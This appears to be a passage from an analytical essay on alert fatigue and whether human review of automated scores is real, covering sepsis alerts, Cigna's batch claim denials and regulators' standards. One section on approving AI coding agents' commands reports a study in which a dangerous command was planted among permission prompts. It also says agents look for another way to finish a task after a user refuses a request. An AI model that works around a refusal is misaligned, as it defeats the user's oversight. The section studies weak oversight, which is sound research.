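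If a clinician's action level is 10%, meaning she acts when the chance of sepsis is above that, looking at a patient whose chance is 13% can change what she does. In the Michigan example, 25 of the 188 flagged patients had sepsis. Without looking, she would act on all 188. If she looks first, she acts on the 71 or so who look unwell, 17 of whom have sepsis, and leaves the other 117, eight of whom have it. Looking spares about 109 patients an unnecessary response and misses eight cases, which is nearly 14 spared for each one missed. With a 10% action level, she accepts nine false alerts per real one, so by her own standard looking was worthwhile.

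For a reviewer who acts when the probability reaches 50%, a quick look that can at most double or halve the odds can change the outcome only if the score implies a probability between 33% and 67%. For a reviewer who acts at 10%, the range is 5% to 18%. A fuller review that can shift the odds up to tenfold in either direction widens these ranges to 9–91% and 1–53%. A nurse's review of the same alert can therefore affect whether she calls a doctor, which she would do at a low probability, but not whether she gives antibiotics, which she would do only at a high one.

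Three independent weak findings, each with a weight of 2, have a combined weight of 8, which raises a 13% chance to 54%. But collecting them takes time, and the analysts with 3,000 alerts a day had 1.2 minutes per alert. The findings also have to be new, because a nurse who rereads the pulse and breathing rate that produced the score learns almost nothing. Security analysts often start from a much lower chance. If one alert in 1,000 is real, the findings need a combined weight of 999 to reach even odds.

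The illustration leaves out that real evidence varies in strength. Most checks find only weak evidence, but occasionally one finds something decisive, such as a note that the patient came back from surgery an hour ago. A reviewer who has stopped checking out of fatigue will miss those cases, but can leave almost the same record as one who checks every time and reasons soundly, because both dismiss nearly every alert.

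### Denials signed in batches

Doctors at the American insurer Cigna apparently rejected some claims without reviewing them at all. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", in which software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. Cigna pays the claim if the codes match and otherwise sends it to a medical director, a doctor it employs. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file.

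Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. If he or she had done nothing else for eight hours a day, that would have left about ten seconds for each claim.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and the test confirmed the vitamin D deficiency that his doctor suspected. Cigna ruled the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of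 people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna (2023) called this portrayal inaccurate and said that the software only matches codes and is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. It runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. In a longer statement, Cigna gives these figures and arguments:

- The process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures.
- Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it, and the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims.
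- A physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code, or appeal.
- Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied claim.
- Medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match.

Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. The 94% covers claims that no doctor needed to see, so it doesn't show how doctors treated the rest. Resubmission solves the problem if the mismatch was a clerical error, but a patient with an unlisted reason for the test needs somebody to read the file. The last point is in dispute. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

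The process has an economic rationale. Former executives said that handling a denial the ordinary way can cost a few hundred dollars, roughly as much as the tests. Before 2014, Cigna paid every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. Its officials estimated that putting the test on the PxDx list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 of those claims a year and save about $2.4 million. If the former employees are right, no doctor read the files before or after the change, and Cigna only switched the default outcome from payment to denial.

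In a proposed class action, patients allege that Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed parts of the suit but let others go ahead because Cigna's terms require a medical director to evaluate whether care was needed, according to Courthouse News. In its answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary but denied breaking the law. The parties were still questioning witnesses in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026), so no court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

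### Approving what an AI agent does

Programmers who use AI coding agents also approve requests in quick succession. An agent writes code and runs commands on the programmer's computer, asking permission before some commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the work plans the agent shows them.

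The 97% doesn't prove that users click without reading, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. To test whether they do, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with desensitisation, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may simply have been the faster clickers.

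An automated check that Anthropic had built blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check would have let through, so adding their review would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. These figures call for caution because Anthropic designed the study and published the results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with the check. The article also doesn't say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, although refusing a clearly dangerous command was an easy task.

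In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for agent use. Warning developers about the risks may therefore do little to restore scrutiny. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

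Some approval prompts give the user almost nothing to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to the problems in 31 of them. These prompts show a command but not what it will do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In the odds calculation, reading such a prompt has a weight close to 1, so even a careful reader's odds barely change.

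A refusal may not change the outcome either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way to finish the task after a user turns down a request. This helps when the user objected only to one command, but not when the user objected to the purpose of the action.

### Why override rates mislead

An approval rate of 97%, like a high override rate, doesn't show whether the decisions were appropriate, but hospitals still rely on such figures. Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for a usable measure of alert fatigue (*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, 2026). Only one review stated how to tell whether alert fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve reported the number of alerts and ten the override rate, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

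Ray and colleagues argue that the right remedy depends on the pattern of overrides. If clinicians override every type of alert at a similar rate, they have probably stopped telling alerts apart, and the hospital should send fewer, better ones. If they wrongly override one type in particular, they may be misjudging that risk. Making the severity clearer would then help more than sending fewer alerts of that type, which could hide real dangers.

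One proposal, offered as a hypothesis for others to test, is to measure alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. This would miss alert fatigue in a hospital where staff had already given up on the alerts when measurement began, because there would be no fall left to record. It also needs someone to judge which responses were appropriate, and the studies of medication alerts disagreed widely about that.

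Responses can be compared across scores in the same way as across types of alert. Suppose three wards each receive 1,000 alerts, 900 with low scores and 100 with high scores. On each ward, 5% of the low-score alerts and half of the high-score alerts are real, for a total of 95 real cases. Suppose also that staff do not distinguish real cases from false alarms within either group.

| | Low-score alerts overridden | High-score alerts overridden | All alerts overridden | Real cases acted on |
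|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 900 | About 10 of 95 |
| Ward B | 855 of 900 (95%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 900 | About 30 of 95 |
| Ward C | 900 of 900 (100%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 900 | 50 of 95 |

All three wards have an override rate of 90%, but Ward B reaches three times as many real cases as Ward A, where staff respond the same way whatever the score. Ward C does better than either, although its staff act on high scores and dismiss low ones without using their own judgment, as a short program could. Ward B would do better by following the score, just as the students who gave a good warning cue too little weight would have done better by following the cue.

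### Six ways to test a review

A team can use its existing records to compare responses by score band, check the time per alert and compare cases around the threshold. Planted cases, random checks and reviews with the score hidden take up reviewers' time. The table shows what each test would find in three kinds of team.

| Test | Staff dismiss every alert | Staff follow the score | Staff judge each case |
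|---|---|---|---|
| Response by score band | No response in any band | Response jumps from none to all | Response rises with the score, and follows the facts within each band |
| Time per alert | Seconds | Often seconds | Longer for harder cases |
| Planted cases | They miss the real ones | They miss those where the score is wrong | They catch most |
| Random checks below the cut-off | Same result for all three | Same result for all three | Same result for all three |
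| Review with the score hidden | Reviewers act on cases that staff dismissed | Reviewers depart from the score | Reviewers mostly agree with staff |
| Comparison around the threshold | Treatment does not change | Treatment rises sharply | Treatment rises where the extra attention finds something |

Comparing response rates across score bands reveals the uniform dismissals on Ward A, but it can't distinguish staff who follow the score from staff who use their own judgment, since both respond more often to higher scores. To distinguish them, the team has to look at alerts within a single band. Ward B acted on 45 low-score alerts. If staff had chosen those alerts at random, about two would be real. If 15 were real, staff would be noticing something the score had missed. The team needs to know which alerts turned out to be real, and a single band on one ward may contain too few real alerts to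 tell.

**Time per alert.** A very short review time is strong evidence that the reviewer did not examine the case. Nobody reads a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, though someone may correctly recognise a repeated alert that fast. A long time is much weaker evidence of careful review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had written for open-source projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yet the median time from the arrival of a code change to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. A manager who saw only that increase might conclude that reviewers had become more careful, but the changes had probably just waited longer in the queue.

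Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were approving changes by habit as their workload grew. The same pool of reviewers approved fewer human-written changes over those months, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. But all four main agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved and deserved more approvals. The fall in comments is also weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change than when they send it back. Recording whether reviewers opened the file before deciding, and what else they looked at, would be more useful than measuring elapsed time.

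**Planted cases** come closest to the fixed-score test, because the team can give reviewers two cases with the same score but different facts and see whether the outcomes differ. Anthropic's dangerous command was a planted case among ordinary ones. A security team can safely simulate an attack. A hospital can use past patients in a practice copy of its record system, since invented patients in the live queue would take attention from real ones.

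Tests with planted cases tend to overstate how well reviewers perform. People look harder when they know they are being tested, and adding realistic cases to a queue makes such cases less rare, which the luggage-screening results suggest would make people better at finding them. Small tests are also imprecise. If a team catches five of ten planted cases, its true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%. Anthropic's 13.6%, with 1,053 testers, is accurate to about two percentage points for those testers and commands. A fair test also includes harmless cases with high scores, since a team that accepts every alert would catch all the planted attacks.

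**Random checks below the cut-off** involve properly examining a random sample of the alerts that nobody opened. This is the only test here that covers cases no reviewer saw, but because it samples only those cases, it doesn't show how staff handle the alerts they do open. It also takes a lot of staff time when real cases are rare. In the security team that leaves 2,640 alerts a day unopened, checking 300 at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. If none of the 300 were real, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 26 real alerts a day. If one alert in 1,000 were real, a sample of 300 would contain no real alerts about three times in four.

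The sample also leaves out events that raised no alert, such as four of the 11 successful attacks at the Illinois supercomputing centre. A hospital can count missed cases of sepsis from patients' records without sampling.

To measure how much the score affects decisions, a second group of reviewers can judge the same cases without seeing the score or the alert. Suppose 100 cases have high scores and 100 have low ones. The usual staff, who see the scores, treat 80 of the high-score cases and 10 of the low-score cases, while the second group treats 50 and 30. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the score changed the handling of at least 50 of the 200 cases.

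A good score should influence decisions, so if staff who see the score decide differently from study reviewers who don't, that alone doesn't show whether the score made decisions better or worse. The team also has to find out which patients needed treatment and compare how often each group was right. Even with the score hidden, reviewers can still see the blood pressure and breathing rate used to calculate it. They also have more time than the usual staff, so a difference between the groups may come from the time rather than the score.

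The Stanford researchers estimated their alert's effect by comparing patients just below and just above its threshold. Suppose that at another hospital, where the threshold is 25, staff give antibiotics to 20% of patients whose scores peak at 24 and 75% of those whose scores peak at 25. The two groups are about equally ill, so the alert determined whether about 55 in every 100 patients at the threshold got antibiotics. If the two rates were the same, the alert would have changed nothing, either because staff ignored it or because they had already decided.

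A jump in antibiotic use at the alert threshold doesn't by itself show that staff defer to the score. An alert may bring a doctor to the bedside, where she finds an infection and treats it, as intended. To distinguish this from automatic treatment, a hospital would check how many of the extra patients who received antibiotics had an infection. The comparison also applies only to patients near the threshold, so a hospital can't use it to learn how staff respond to a score of 90. If nurses delay entering vital signs to avoid an alert, patients just below the threshold are no longer comparable with those just above it.

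### What regulators ask of human review

Regulators have so far said more about who must carry out a review than about whether it changes anything. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people safeguards against decisions that software makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, a data protection advisory body, states that an organisation can't avoid these rules by adding a nominal reviewer. Oversight must be meaningful rather than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), restates this standard. People can also ask for human intervention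 after an automated decision, and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has told organisations that this can't be a token gesture either.

A nurse who needs a physician's approval to depart from a sepsis protocol would lack the required authority. Doctors who sign denials without opening the file would not meet the requirement to consider all the relevant data, though the GDPR doesn't govern Cigna's American claims. The harder case is the nurse in the odds calculation, who has the authority to disagree and looks at every patient but never finds enough evidence to change her mind. The data requirement would help her most, because a fuller review produces stronger evidence, but it would take time that she may not have.

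Article 14 of the EU's AI Act focuses on design. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard or reverse that output in a particular case. An override button meets part of this requirement even if staff on a ward never have grounds to use it.

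In the United States, human review helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device. The current policy is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January. Software that supports clinicians' decisions can avoid regulation as a device if it meets four criteria. The fourth, as quoted in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that clinicians must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

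The FDA treats time as part of a clinician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation independently. According to CITI Program, a training organisation, the agency reasons that clinicians making critical, urgent decisions lack time for this review, and that people over-rely on automated suggestions especially in urgent settings. Software for such decisions therefore generally fails the fourth criterion. The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. Hospitals can still use software that fails the criterion, but it can fall under the rules for medical devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical.

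## Workflows that give reviewers time to judge

Most nurses and doctors don't have time to review a case thoroughly enough to overrule a score. Hospitals have tried to make that time in four ways: matching the number of alerts to the staff available, having a dedicated nurse read the alerts first, interrupting staff only for the most serious alerts, and showing warnings in the record without interrupting anyone. Most working systems combine two or more of these, so their results rarely isolate the effect of any one.

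### Fitting the threshold to the staff

A hospital that sets its threshold from review capacity starts with its staff and works backwards:

1. It decides who will review the alerts and how many hours a day they have.
2. It times a proper review and works out how many the reviewers can complete.
3. It runs the model on past patients and finds the threshold that would have produced that many alerts.
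4. It runs the model silently on current patients, while clinicians check a sample of the cases it flags and the cases it leaves out.
5. It switches the alerts on, and repeats the exercise when its staffing or its patients change.

A higher alert threshold can help reviewers with limited time find more sepsis, even though the software flags fewer of the patients who have it. Suppose a hospital has 100 encounters a day and one nurse with three hours for alerts. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, she can complete 12. At the lower of the two thresholds that Dutta and colleagues tested at Mass General Brigham, the software would flag about 21 patients a day, of whom 2.4 would have sepsis on average. If she reviewed them in order of arrival, she would reach 12 and find about 1.4 cases. At the higher threshold, the software would flag only nine patients, 1.8 of them with sepsis, and she would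 have time for all of them.

She could do at least as well at the lower threshold by reviewing the highest scores first, since the same nine patients would top her list. With a little over five hours, she could review all 21, and the lower threshold would be better. So the case for the higher threshold is partly that everyone in the hospital knows each alert gets a review and patients below the threshold get none.

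Duke University Hospital chose its thresholds this way for Sepsis Watch, a system for its emergency department, which has about 200 visits a day. Duke's earlier alerts for deteriorating patients had caused alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. The team then ran the model silently for three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay to check the threshold. On an average day, about seven patients were at high risk and about 14 met the criteria for sepsis, far below the agreed limit.

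Other teams choose what share of cases they want to catch and accept the number of alerts that results. Johns Hopkins set the threshold for its Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at each hospital to catch 80% of past sepsis cases. The University of California San Diego did the same for COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) evaluated in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. For a given model at a given hospital, setting either the sensitivity or the number of alerts determines the other, so improving both requires a better model.

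### A nurse who reads the alerts first

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California went furthest in separating the people who read alerts from the people who care for patients. Their Advance Alert Monitor estimates, every hour, the risk that a ward patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe what happens when the 12-hour risk reaches 8%:

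1. A specially trained nurse, working remotely, sees the alert and reviews the patient's chart. Ward staff don't see the score.
2. If the chart supports the alert, she contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who has no regular patients of her own.
3. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the physician.
4. The physician decides what to do, which can mean moving the patient to intensive care, asking for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.
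5. The remote nurse follows the case to check that the assessment took place.

The rapid-response nurse has three hours to act, and compliance has stayed above 90%, according to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023). Unlike the sepsis protocols that nurses complained about, this rule requires an assessment and a conversation but doesn't dictate treatment. However, Kaiser measures compliance by a standard phrase that the nurse enters in the record, which shows that the nurse documented a response but gives little indication of how careful the assessment was.

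Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold after a hospital had adopted the system with 28,462 in which a patient would have set off an alert had the system been running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group had died, compared with 20.4% of the second. After adjustment for illness, age and the general trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimated that the system saved 520 lives a year (range 209 to 831).

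Unlike the RWJBarnabas announcement, the study also reports the death rate among patients who never set off an alert. Their risk of death fell by 3%, which could be due to chance. That makes a general improvement a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out better care for the sickest patients in particular.

It is harder to say how the system worked. The researchers found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign checks, treatments or care directives, and they acknowledge that a wider change in hospital culture may have produced the result. Nurses' visits to high-risk patients who had not triggered an alert may also account for some of the lives saved. Over 43 months, 43,949 stays reached the threshold, which is about 34 a day across 19 hospitals, or fewer than two per hospital. A rapid-response nurse on duty day and night would have had many hours left over, and AHRQ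 notes that the job included visiting high-risk patients without waiting for an alert.

At Duke, a rapid-response nurse who also had patients elsewhere in the hospital reviewed the software's output first. She carried a tablet with a list of patients and phoned the emergency physician about everyone who had sepsis or was at high risk. Patients went onto the treatment list only after the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible, had reviewed the case and agreed. In the first version of the software, the nurse could "snooze" a patient, hiding them from the list for 12 hours. The second version removed this option and kept every patient visible.

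Duke also found that messages could stall when passed along a chain of staff. At first the nurse called the charge nurse who managed intake and relied on her to tell the bedside nurse. The team soon changed this so that the nurse called the bedside nurse directly. Small details like this take a long time to find, and they are one reason a hospital can't just buy the model and expect the workflow to come with it.

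### Interrupting only for the gravest alerts

A hospital that wants to keep pop-ups can make them rare. COMPOSER calculates an hourly sepsis risk score for patients in two emergency departments. When a patient's data look unlike anything in its training set, it labels the case "indeterminate" and sends no alert, which reduced false alarms by 75% in earlier tests. It also sends no alert if staff have already started sepsis treatment.

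Nurses saw 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 each. The pop-up appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart, gave the model's main reasons and offered three answers: no infection suspected, treatment already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". Doctors at the Pennsylvania hospital could not find the second answer on their own alert. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of the alerts without answering. The pattern held for the five months of the study, which is too short to rule out later fatigue.

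In those five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% would have died without the alerts, which would mean about 22 more patients survived. But the death rate before the system went live was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical forecast that the rate would have risen without the alerts. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

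The number of alerts also looks small for an effect of that size. Nurses received about 1,100 alerts during the study. If one in five was right, as earlier tests of the model suggested, the alerts reached some 225 patients with sepsis, of whom about 26 would have been expected to die. Saving 22 of those 26 would be extraordinary. The alerts may have been more accurate in use than in testing, or may have reached patients who were sicker than average. Months of preparation and training may also have made staff quicker to recognise sepsis with or without an alert, as the researchers speculate.

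Sorting medication alerts into tiers applies the same principle. A committee of doctors and pharmacists assigns the tiers based on how badly a patient could be hurt and how often past overrides turned out to be right. An order that triggers a top-tier alert can't go ahead until the prescriber changes it or gets approval. Middle-tier alerts remain ordinary pop-ups, and bottom-tier alerts appear as a line of text beside the order. Sorting by alert type alone would not have set the UCSF alert apart, so the size of an overdose has to count as well.

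Suppose a clinic's prescribers see 100 pop-ups a week. Seventy are allergy and duplicate-drug warnings, and 5% of those are valid. Moving those 70 to the bottom tier leaves 30 pop-ups, but three or four valid warnings a week will no longer interrupt anyone. Before making the change, the clinic should read those valid warnings and see whether any could have led to serious harm. Afterwards, it can keep the old rules running silently and check what happened to the patients whose orders would have triggered a pop-up.

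A short delay can similarly reduce unnecessary alarms from bedside monitors. If a patient moves a hand and the oxygen reading dips for eight seconds, a monitor that waits 15 seconds before sounding will stay silent. The remaining alarms start 15 seconds late, which matters little when oxygen falls slowly but a great deal when the heart has stopped. A hospital can therefore replay recorded readings to see which alarms a delay would remove, and set no delay for the most dangerous heart rhythms.

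### Showing a warning without interrupting

TREWS lets clinicians choose when to review a sepsis warning in the patient's record. A doctor or other prescriber can open a page that shows why the software flagged the patient, then record whether the patient has sepsis. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the version used at Johns Hopkins waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, because clinicians had asked for that. This delays the warning but gives the clinician something concrete to check.

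Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts, or roughly nine a day at each. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of them, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they judged. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. The commentary gives much of the credit to the nurses and doctors who helped design TREWS, but notes that the two systems also differ in their training data, setting and the support they received.

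Among patients with sepsis in the Johns Hopkins records, emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than others to record a judgement within three hours, and so were clinicians who had recently dealt with another alert. Clinicians answered alerts faster in the morning and early afternoon. They were less likely to respond in time if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which fits the New York finding about reminders per visit. Apart from age over 70, no patient characteristic made much difference to whether anyone answered.

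Clinicians wrongly dismissed 712 of the 2,463 alerts (29%) about patients who had sepsis and received a full course of antibiotics. They did so more often in the evening and at night, and when the patient was younger, lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill in general. By the fixed-score test, this is mostly human judgement, because the decisions depended heavily on facts about the patient. But these clinicians gave the software the least weight for patients who didn't look like typical sepsis cases, where its help would have been most valuable.

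According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, among 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest. The comparison is biased in favour of the alerts, because clinicians confirm the clearer cases sooner and miss more of the complicated ones. Adjustment can remove only the part of that difference that the record captures.

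In a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, emergency department patients received either standard care or standard care plus a quiet warning from Epic's first sepsis model, shown in the record to a team of physicians and pharmacists. Patients in the warning group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner, and the hospital ended the trial early to switch the warning on for everyone. This account comes from Epic's director of nursing, interviewed by Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Boussina and colleagues, who have no stake in Epic's model, report that the warning group also had more days alive and out of hospital within 28 days, but they call the trial small and note that nobody has yet repeated the result elsewhere.

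Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overstate it, because researchers are most likely to stop when chance has pushed the results upwards. Even so, the model that performed so poorly at Michigan may have helped patients in this trial, where its warning went to a pharmacist and a physician who were ready to act on it. By contrast, the display on the cardiac ward, which staff didn't have to act on, brought no benefit in its trial. The two trials differ in too many ways to prove that the team explains the different results, but a passive display depends on somebody having the job of looking at it.

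### Randomised and other evidence

Only some of this evidence comes from trials that assigned patients or wards at random.

| System | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Randomised** | | |
| SCREEN, Saudi Arabia | Wards with and without a sepsis alert | Fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days |
| MetroHealth | Patients with and without a displayed warning | Antibiotics almost an hour sooner |
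| Thai emergency department | Sepsis alert and usual care | 68% treated within an hour, against about 60% |
| Deterioration alerts to a rapid response team | Patients with and without alerts | Shorter stays, no change in deaths |
| **Not randomised** | | |
| Kaiser | Hospitals before and after a staggered rollout | 16% lower risk of death |
| COMPOSER | Two departments before and after | Deaths 1.9 points below the forecast |
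| TREWS | Patients with and without a prompt confirmation | Deaths 3.3 points lower |

SCREEN is by far the largest of the randomised trials. It covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards at five hospitals, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). The alert first ran silently on every ward. Every two months, five more randomly chosen wards began showing it to staff, until all of them did. This stepped-wedge design lets a hospital introduce a system everywhere while still comparing wards at the same moment. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were significantly lower with the alert, as Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports. Staff were also more likely to test for lactate, a sign of poor blood flow, and to order fluids.

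The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the first waves of COVID-19. Wards moved only from silent to active alerts, so the unscreened patients came mostly from the early months and the screened ones from the later months. The result therefore depends on how well the analysis allowed for the pandemic. The alert used only the three-point sepsis score that staff can work out by hand, so a hospital doesn't need an advanced model to benefit from an alert.

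The trial of alerts to a rapid response team is the closest randomised test of Kaiser's design, and it found no fall in deaths or transfers to intensive care. Escobar and colleagues, who cite it, call it more rigorous than their own study but much smaller, so it may have missed a modest benefit. It also had no remote nurse to screen the alerts. The Thai result comes from *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review in which only three of 11 studies assessed patient outcomes or care rather than accuracy alone. Sepsis Watch isn't in the table because the 2020 paper on it reports no outcomes. The paper's treatment figures, such as the 51% of patients who received antibiotics and two tests within three hours, describe the hospital before the launch.

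None of these randomised trials compared two ways of delivering the same alert. They support the claim that an alert can help, but they don't show whether a dedicated reviewer works better than a rare pop-up or a quiet display.

### Decisions that move to the threshold or the screener

One objection to all four designs is that they still use a threshold, a tier or a screening nurse to decide which cases staff never examine. At Kaiser's threshold, the model catches 49% of the patients who go on to deteriorate. About half of the patients who died in hospital during the study never reached the threshold, although some of these deaths were probably expected. Ward staff had to notice these patients without help from the software.

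A screening nurse can also make mistakes that nobody else sees. At Michigan, alerts flagged 188 patients in every 1,000 encounters, and 25 of them had sepsis. If a nurse read their charts and passed on 90% of the real cases and 30% of the false ones, ward staff would hear about 71 or 72 patients instead of 188, and nearly a third of these would have sepsis. But the nurse would also screen out two or three patients with sepsis, and ward staff would not hear about them.

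Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the 188 the ward could have examined properly without the screener. If staff had time for only 72 and took them as they came, they would have reached about nine or ten of the patients with sepsis, compared with 22 or 23 using the screener. If they had time to examine all 188 properly, they would have found two or three more cases without it. The objection therefore holds for a well-staffed ward but not for an overloaded one. On an overloaded ward, who gets examined already depends on how far down the queue staff get, which changes whenever someone is off sick.

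A screener's decisions are also easier to check. A hospital can list the alerts she dismissed and have a second nurse review a random sample. It can't check alerts that 200 clinicians closed in passing the same way, because no one can tell which of those got a real review. This advantage disappears if nobody does the checking. A screener who reads alerts all day, most of them false, is as prone to the cry wolf effect as anyone else, and her fatigue would affect every ward she covers. The tests for ward staff, such as planted cases, apply to her as well.

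Another drawback, which is harder to measure, is that nurses who know a colleague is watching the scores remotely may watch their own patients less closely, as the students did with an alarm they trusted. Escobar and colleagues looked for harm to patients who set off no alert and found none, which is some reassurance about Kaiser's hospitals.

### What it costs in staff

A dedicated reviewer is expensive because someone has to be there at all hours. Kaiser allotted each hospital the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses, which is enough to keep one nurse on duty around the clock (168 hours a week divided by 40), before allowing for holidays and sickness. Across 19 hospitals, this makes about 80 full-time posts, not counting the remote nurses. If Escobar and colleagues are right that the programme saved 520 lives a year, that is six or seven for each post, or between two and three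 at the low end of their range. Few hospital programmes would look better, but the study was not randomised, so the estimate is uncertain.

The remote nurses are affordable because 21 hospitals share them. The 19 hospitals in the study had about 34 newly flagged patients a day, or roughly one every 42 minutes. A single hospital with its own remote nurse would have paid for a whole day of work to screen fewer than two patients. Escobar and colleagues warn that the approach may not be feasible for many hospitals. Small ones might manage it by joining a group, or by giving the job to a nurse who has other duties, as Duke did.

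Building the system takes time too. Duke estimated that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four people working for a year, not counting the students and trainees who helped. In the month before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the rapid-response nurses and the emergency physicians, who had rarely dealt with each other. After the launch, the nurse had up to 21 patients a day to discuss by phone. At ten minutes a call, that would take three and a half hours of her day and the same amount of the physicians' time.

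COMPOSER needs no new staff positions because it spreads its alerts over about 140 nurses, who each see one about every 18 days. This avoids overloading them but gives them little practice. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians who had recently handled an alert were more likely to respond to the next one, so a hospital that spreads its alerts this thinly may need regular training to compensate.
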